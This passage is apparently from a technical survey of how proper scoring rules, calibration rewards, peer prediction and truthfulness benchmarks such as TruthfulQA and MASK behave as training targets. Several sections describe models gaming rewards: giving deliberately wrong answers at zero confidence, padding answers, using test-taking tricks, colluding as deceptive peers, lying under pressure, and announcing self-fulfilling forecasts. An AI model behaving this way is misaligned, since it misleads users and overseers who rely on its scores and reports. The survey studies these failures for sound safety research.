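| Keeping data private | No data passes from one part of the system to another | Channels missing from the system's description, such as the timing of messages |
| Respecting a spending limit | The total of all payments stays under the limit | Whether the purchases were sensible |
| Honesty | An answer matches a stored fact | What the model believes |
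| Harmlessness | A reply contains none of the listed phrases | What a reader could do with the reply |

For the first two properties, the developer can often enforce the limit in software instead of training for it, for example by blocking a payment whatever the model requests. Honesty and harmlessness can't be enforced this way, because honesty depends on the model's beliefs and harm depends on events in the world, and a program has exact access to neither. Developers can also prove limits on how a neural network responds to small changes in its input, but that is a much narrower property than good behaviour.

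### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to extend formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the physical world. The framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may also be a bound on the probability of violating the specification.

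For example, an AI system might control the gates of a dam. In the world model, the water rises by at most 0.2 metres an hour, and the gates take two hours to open, after which the water stops rising. The specification is that water never flows over the top. If the system always starts to open the gates when the water is half a metre below the top, the level can rise by at most another 0.4 metres, so the verifier can prove that the dam is safe. But if a storm raises the water by 0.3 metres an hour, the level rises by 0.6 metres and the dam overflows, even though every step of the proof was correct.

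Critics argue that the guarantee depends almost entirely on the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about the symbols in a model, and that nobody has models of biology or society detailed enough to rule out the most serious threats from AI. This objection is strong for a system that talks to millions of people, because no one can specify what manipulation or a dangerous idea would look like in such a model. It is weaker for a dam, where engineers already estimate the worst storm and can add a safety margin. The framework also allows world models to include uncertainty about their own accuracy, though someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is enough.

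Optimization makes that decision harder. Suppose the developers train the dam's controller to store as much water as the proof allows. The controller will learn to open the gates only when the water is 0.4 metres below the top. The verifier still accepts it, but the dam now overflows whenever the water rises faster than 0.2 metres an hour, while the original controller could handle 0.25.

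## Scoring rules that reward honest reports

An exact checker can't test honesty directly, but it can sometimes establish whether a claim was true. Developers can then reward a chatbot using a proper scoring rule, which scores the probability it reports against the outcome so that reporting its true belief gives the best expected score. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Witkowski (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, traces such rules to the 1950s, when meteorologists developed them to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters.

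### Why the Brier score is proper

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p, but reports q. For a single forecast, the Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared gap between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So the Brier score is strictly proper.

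A rule that penalizes the gap between forecast and outcome, instead of the square of that gap, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score.

The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the penalty that even an honest forecaster should expect. Weather forecasters can't change the weather, so this term doesn't affect what they report. But a chatbot that states its confidence in its own answer has chosen the event it is predicting. It can lower its penalty by choosing an event that is easy to predict, and the easiest is a wrong answer given with zero confidence.

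### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Brier score alone, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. The usual reward for reasoning models, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, encourages accuracy but does not reward a model for reporting low confidence when it is guessing.

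Damani and colleagues combined the two in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that chance accurately. For example, with honest reporting, the expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. Claiming certainty in the first answer would lower its expected reward to 0.20.

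It might seem that any strictly proper rule would work in place of the Brier score, but the log score does not. With natural logarithms, an honest model then expects

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
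| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every reward in the table makes it optimal to report honest confidence in a given answer, but two of them can make a deliberately wrong answer optimal. Under the log score, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right earns a higher expected reward by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence. Doubling the weight on the Brier penalty causes the same problem when that chance is below 50%.

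### Which calibration rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards avoid this. They let the reward depend on the stated confidence c in any smooth way, with f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Honest confidence is optimal if there is a function w(c), never negative, for which

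f′(c) = (1 − c) × w(c) and g′(c) = −c × w(c).

Under this condition, the slope of an honest model's expected reward is f(c) − g(c). The most likely answer is therefore always the best choice if a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one at every confidence level. Because f never decreases and g never increases, checking the lowest confidence level is enough.

With the log score, a right answer can score lower than a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 10%, a right answer scores 1 + log 0.1, or −1.30, while a wrong one scores log 0.9, or −0.11. With the Brier penalty, a right answer always scores 2c more than a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence.

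The log score can be fixed by giving it a small enough weight and keeping stated confidence away from 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward is a weighted mixture of simple quizzes, plus a constant and a nonnegative bonus for right answers. Each quiz gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts enough for a wrong answer that guessing is worthwhile only above some confidence. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

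The function w sets the penalty for a mistake in stated confidence at each confidence level. Two rewards can therefore both be highest for honest reports but push an imperfect model in different directions, because one penalizes overconfidence more and the other underconfidence. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, models mostly showed the bias expected from their reward. A developer should not assume that a proper rule will balance a model's errors between overconfidence and underconfidence.

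### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in their main experiment. They adapted 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program marked the answer right only if it exactly matched the stored answer.

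The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The other six datasets covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
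| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained on correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward removed nearly all the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibration-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

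The results on other datasets are much weaker. An average error of 0.21 is better than 0.46, but it is still too large for a user to rely on the stated confidence. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question across samples, with confidences that added up to more than 1. The gain on HotpotQA also depended on the model. For Qwen3-8B, calibration training reduced the error only to 0.23, from 0.36 with correctness training.

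A model can also look well calibrated by accident. The correctness-trained model nearly always claimed to be 85–100% sure, so it looked well calibrated on one common-sense test where it was right about 90% of the time, though it was no better at recognizing its own mistakes.

Damani and colleagues tested models on a toy task of guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution. The model trained with the log score soon exploited it by giving an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34%. On HotpotQA, however, the log-trained model kept an accuracy of 59.5% and showed no sign of deliberate mistakes.

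Tan and colleagues found the exploit in more realistic training. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on their version of HotpotQA, which has missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
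| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, where the theory predicts that giving up earns more reward. Both unsafe rewards drove accuracy almost to zero on one set of difficult mathematics problems. They did little harm on ordinary HotpotQA, so a developer who tested an unsafe reward on one dataset could miss a problem that appears on another.

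Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the method to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be right, the model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, against 0.65 for a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times. However, its first answer was right 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model.

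All of these rewards depend on the checker. A model trained against exact string matching learns to predict whether its answer will match the string. If the company in the earlier examples used its raters as the checker, its chatbot would score highest by reporting the probability that a rater will approve, even when it predicts the rater will be wrong.

### Scoring answers against one another

For many questions there is no checker at all. Peer prediction, a method from economics, instead scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. It works as follows:

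1. Several participant models answer the same question separately.
2. The evaluator picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. A further model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer without seeing the source's answer.
4. The expert reads the source's answer and makes a second estimate.
5. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
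6. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up each participant's scores.

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, the source gains log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the source loses the same amount. The expert can also receive a log score for its own two estimates, which gives it a reason to report them honestly. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer and can be much weaker than the participants.

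Qiu and colleagues prove that this scheme is incentive compatible under stated assumptions. If every participant gives its real answer and every expert reports its real probabilities, nobody can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score than this honest one. This is because an honest source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer can't make it more informative, and it also misleads an expert who takes the answer at face value.

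### What the equilibrium theorem leaves open

To illustrate the theorem, take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Two participants, the source and the target, are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, so they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. An expert who knows this gives each possible answer from the target a 50% chance before seeing the source's answer, and then raises that to 68% for the answer the source gives. The source scores log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if the two agree, and log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, if they disagree.

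| Source's policy | Target's policy | Source's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.07 |
| Always gives the opposite of its real answer | Honest | −0.21 |
| Always gives the opposite of its real answer | Same as the source | 0.07 |
| Always says "yes" | Same as the source | 0.31 |

The second row is the case that the theorem rules out, where one participant lies and scores lower as a result. But if both participants reverse their answers, they score exactly as well as if both were honest. This is also an equilibrium, because a participant who alone switched to honesty would disagree with the other. So the theorem guarantees that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but it doesn't determine which of the two equally good equilibria training will reach.

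The last row is not an equilibrium, because the expert's probabilities are wrong. An expert who noticed the pattern would expect "yes" both times, and the source would earn nothing. Until then, the two participants earn more than four times the honest score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, but not a group that colludes.

An honest answer can also be false. In the theorem, an honest answer is the one the participant privately holds, which may be a mistake it shares with models trained on similar text.

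The theorem also assumes a shared prior, meaning that all participants and experts assign the same probabilities to every combination of real answers. Models trained on different data won't do this. A second theorem relaxes the assumption: each model's prior is drawn from a common population, and the priors can differ only by a limited amount. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone.

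"Enough" can be a lot. The theorem asks for at least

(16K/ε) × log(K/ε + A/δ)

participants and the same number of experts. Here A is the number of possible answers and δ is the permitted chance of failure. K adds two limits, both on a logarithmic scale: how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's, and how far two models' priors can differ. For a four-option question with K = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 of each. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its results have to stand without the theorem's support.

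### How peer prediction performed

In that experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores, without telling it which answers were correct. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

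More surprisingly, in the evaluation tests, the scores separated honest from deceptive participants better when the expert was much weaker than the participants, even when they were more than 100 times its size. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror hearing a witness. A capable juror can work out the answer with little help, but a weak one relies on the testimony, so a false statement harms the weak juror's prediction more and lowers the witness's score more.

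This is promising for supervising strong models, but the scores were often unreliable on individual questions. Depending on the pairing of expert and participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, scores on single answers were negatively correlated with correctness. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

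Collusion also mattered in practice. With a seven-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honesty scored higher than deception when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Collusion had less effect with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Most of the deceptive models had been prompted to deceive, but the pattern held for one that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback. None had trained for long against the peer-prediction score itself, which would be a much harder test than a single round on 120,000 fixed pairs.

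### When a prediction changes its outcome

The proof that the Brier score is proper treated p as fixed. But some predictions, called performative predictions, can affect the outcome. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a performative prediction as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

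In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether there will be a run on a bank. If it announces a probability q, the actual probability becomes

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

There are three honest predictions: 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying the Brier penalty to this formula gives the following results.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
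| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This is false, and it makes a run far more likely than an honest prediction of 10% would. Even if the AI had to be honest, the Brier score would give it no reason to prefer predicting 10% to predicting 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem in this example can arise under any strictly proper rule. There are always situations in which the only honest prediction does not have the highest expected score, and under fairly mild assumptions the prediction that does is almost never honest. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring prediction as close to honesty as the developer likes. But such rules are impractical because they make accuracy exponentially more important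 at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the best-scoring prediction arbitrarily close to honesty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for yes-or-no predictions in a particular model of influence.

Changing the training procedure helps more than changing the scoring rule. If training holds the outcomes fixed while it adjusts the prediction, then collects new outcomes and repeats, it doesn't reward predictions for influencing outcomes. Under suitable conditions, it converges to an honest prediction. In the bank example, training that starts at 50% ends at 10%, and training that starts at 70% ends at 90%. Both final predictions are honest, but the bank's chance of survival depends on where training began.

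Ordinary training on past records also holds outcomes fixed. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that the incentive to influence outcomes can return if developers select among deployed models by their scores, or if a model learns to search for the prediction with the highest expected score.

### When a prediction guides a decision

Developers might avoid the problem by asking what would happen under each possible action and then choosing the best one. This creates another incentive to lie, because nobody observes the results of the actions not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a scoring rule can test only the prediction for the chosen action.

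Hudson retells an example by Othman and Sandholm, who first proved that the problem has no simple solution. One action succeeds with probability 50% and another with probability 25%. The decision maker wants success and pays the predictor by the log score. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker picks the first action and the expected score is log 0.5, or −0.69. If the predictor instead reports 20% for the first action and the true 25% for the second, the decision maker picks the second and the lie about the first goes undetected. The expected score improves to −0.56, because a likely failure is easier to predict than an even chance.

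One remedy is for the decision maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance, so that any prediction might be tested. But the decision maker must then sometimes take actions that look terrible. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study experts who recommend an action and predict its result. Paying such an expert in proportion to the value of the outcome makes it optimal for the expert to recommend the best action, but the decision maker must state what every outcome is worth. This is a serious drawback for safety, because developers lack a complete statement of what people value. An expert may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules for this case.

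Hudson instead uses two or more predictors and gives each one its own score minus the average of the others' scores. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable outcome, because that makes the task equally easier for the others. Under a suitable decision rule, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and the predictors report honestly on that action. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, so it doesn't cover predictors that share a false belief and would confirm each other's mistake.

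### What an honest probability can leave out

Honest predictions can still mislead if they cover the wrong events. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a manager deciding whether to replace a software system.

| Outcome | Value to the manager | Probability with the old system | Probability with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
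| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

With all four probabilities, the old system is worth 7.6 on average and the new one 7.45, so the manager should keep the old one. Suppose an adviser reports only the total chance of failure, which is 30% for the old system and 25% for the new. If the manager assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, the old system seems to be worth 7.1 and the new one 7.8. The manager then wrongly chooses the new system, although both reported numbers are honest.

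Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule for a single adviser can reliably elicit the distinctions that matter, however the manager makes decisions. They solve this by letting a second adviser split the first one's categories further. If the split changes the decision, the second adviser wins and the first loses. In equilibrium, the first adviser reports the simplest set of categories for which no further split would change the decision. This works only if the manager recognizes that a distinction matters once someone has drawn it.

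A proper scoring rule can therefore make it the best policy for the company's chatbot to say "70%" when it believes that a claim has a 70% chance of passing a check, provided that the chatbot's answer doesn't affect whether the claim passes. This is valuable, but the rule gives no incentive for honesty about claims that nobody will check, the chatbot's own intentions, or facts that nobody thought to ask for. Training on checkable questions might still produce a general habit of honesty, but the scoring rule does not guarantee it.

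## Truthfulness and honesty scores as targets

Scores that developers report as "truthfulness" or "honesty" measure at least three properties. A chatbot is accurate if its beliefs are true, calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it says what it believes. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but a chatbot believes it opened in 1930. If the chatbot answers 1930, it is honest but wrong. If it answers 1932 because the user seems to want that date, it is dishonest even though the answer is true. Either way, it is badly calibrated if it claims certainty about such dates but gets half of them wrong.

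### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and kept the 437 that it didn't consistently get right, then wrote another 380 without testing them. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they were better at imitating what people write. That trend later reversed, and scores came to track general capability closely.

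The TruthfulQA benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always says "No comment" gets a perfect score. Optimizing truthfulness alone would therefore reward a model for not answering. To account for such answers, Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human baseline's.

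The benchmark also has a multiple-choice version, with one true option and four or five false ones. Researchers originally computed the probability the model assigned to each option separately. Many later users showed the model all the options at once. The post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, acknowledges that this allows simple test-taking tricks.

Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (January 2025) demonstrates two tricks for choosing an answer by comparing the options. The first eliminates any option that implies another, since only one can be right. For "Can water be turned into wine?", one option is that Jesus did it and another is that miracles allow it. If either were true, the option "Yes, water can be turned into wine" would also be true, so both must be wrong. The second trick picks the odd one out, which works because many of the false options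 paraphrase one another.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| GPT-4 at its release | 60% |
| Always picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Both tricks, applied perfectly | 79.6% |
| Both tricks, applied by a model that never saw the question | 66.6% |

Turner notes that the 79.6% may be slightly too high because of a logical flaw that Alex Cloud pointed out in the original version of the first trick. The benchmark's creators also checked whether models use these tricks, and found that they probably don't when they see no worked examples first. That is reassuring for a developer who only measures a finished model, but training on the questions supplies the examples, so the model could learn the tricks instead of the facts.

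The authors have since published a version with two options per question, whose scores correlate closely with the old ones. Some answers can still be guessed from their wording. *judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. At those rates, a program that reads only the answers, picks whichever option opens with a negation, and otherwise guesses would be right about 60% of the time (50% + (25% − 6%)/2).

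Researchers still use both multiple-choice and free-answer tests. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses multiple choice because a program can score it without interpreting free text. The scoring is exact, but a model can choose the right option without knowing the fact. Free answers avoid that problem but need a judge. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) regraded free answers with a second AI judge in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, and up to a third of the labels changed.

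### Penalties for wrong answers

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that, to maximize its score, a model should then never abstain, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who choose between models by these scores therefore select for guessing.

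Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6, and one with a 60% chance has an expected score of −0.6.

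Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 easy questions and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 60 | −60 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 45 | 5 | 45 | 30 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues built their safe calibration rewards from this same kind of quiz, so the incentive is sound wherever the answer key is correct. Stating the threshold in the question also lets one model do well at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, the choice of penalty decides which model scores best, because lenient grading favors a model that guesses freely and strict grading favors a cautious one.

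Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

The same study tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty, the remedy raised the score of every model. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

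But a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Some models declined questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless their confidence changed.

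These models had not been trained on stated thresholds. Moon trained a seven-billion-parameter model on them, but it did not consistently follow thresholds that were absent from its training. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two did answer less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed the test Moon had set in advance. Training with a single fixed reward for abstaining looks easier. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

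A developer can also estimate the model's confidence and have ordinary software apply the threshold to decide whether to answer. The system then can't answer more questions as the threshold rises. But the estimates have to be accurate for the questions being asked. When Moon corrected the estimates on one trivia dataset and applied the correction to another, this method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the "I abstain" line.

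### Factuality scores for long answers

An answer several paragraphs long can be partly right, so researchers score it claim by claim. VeriScore, a widely used method, has a language model split the answer into claims, searches the web for each one, and counts how many the evidence supports. Precision is the percentage of claims that are supported. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 60%, while one that makes a single safe claim has a precision of 100%.

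Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as a reward for reinforcement learning and ran into a second problem. They asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Their remedy was a reward with three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W.

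T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, a separate judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

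| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision gave the answers the judge rated lowest. The detail term was meant to stop the model from saying too little, but adding it made the model pad its answers with true but less relevant statements. The relevance term largely fixed this, though weighting detail more heavily brought the padding back.

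The relevance term can add at most 0.1, so it can't offset a large gap in the other two terms. Suppose a useful answer has 30 supported claims out of 50 and an off-topic one has 40 out of 42. With λ at 0.01, the first two terms total 0.62 for the useful answer and 0.97 for the off-topic one, so μ would have to exceed 0.34 to reverse the order. The term can still help in practice because training often compares answers whose scores are much closer.

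In an earlier stage, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter, to 17.5. A reward based on precision can therefore make answers too short or too padded, depending on how the developer applies it.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method and four others. Their run of Chen and colleagues' method raised precision by one to three points and reduced the number of supported claims, but it used only a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence about the full method. On a common benchmark, none of the five methods substantially improved on the untrained model. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance term included. Another of the methods had the highest precision on biographies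 because its answers had shrunk to about a sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

The checker is also poorly suited to heavy optimization. Re-checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points, a bigger change than any training method produced. In an audit of 300 claims, among those on which both human reviewers agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model therefore gains little by inventing facts, but it could gain by avoiding true claims that are hard to find online.

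Newer rewards try to define what a good answer should contain. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes how padding hides errors: if 2 of 10 claims are false, adding 30 true but trivial ones cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%. The model's developers penalize errors in core diagnostic statements more heavily than errors in marginal ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, list key points that each answer should cover. In their experiments, strict rewards for supported claims reduced coverage, while rewards for coverage alone left claims less well supported. A model that answers from supplied documents can also take the shortcut of copying them, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that common defences only move the problem elsewhere.

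### MASK

None of these scores depends on whether the model believes what it says. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure that directly. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which they keep 500 private to detect overfitting. The test works as follows:

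1. The model responds to a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. An AI judge works out which version of the fact each response asserts.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the neutral answers, which stand in for the model's belief. It compares the neutral answers with the truth to measure accuracy.

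Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The automated verdicts agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies matched the verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases.

The honesty score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lies, so evasive answers don't lower it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, so its score is 73.4%. But none of the leading models in the comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. At least 27 points of Claude's score must therefore have come from examples where it was evasive or had no consistent belief.

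This matters more when a developer trains on the score. Suppose a model says under pressure that a product is safe, but says in neutral conversations that it is not. Training can remove the mismatch in four ways.

| What training changes | Does the lie disappear from the score? | Is the model more honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Under pressure, the model now says that the product is unsafe | Yes | Yes |
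| Under pressure, the model avoids the question | Yes | It no longer lies, but it still withholds what it believes |
| The neutral answers become inconsistent | Yes | No |
| The neutral answers now say that the product is safe | Yes | No |

Training only on the pressured answers would not rule out the last two, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. A developer can record the neutral answers before training and reward the model for matching them under pressure. The model then can't earn reward by changing its neutral answers, and if the reward also requires a clear statement, it can't earn reward by evading the question either. The developer should still repeat the neutral questions after training. If accuracy has fallen, or the model more often has no consistent belief, training has probably changed the neutral answers as well as the pressured ones.

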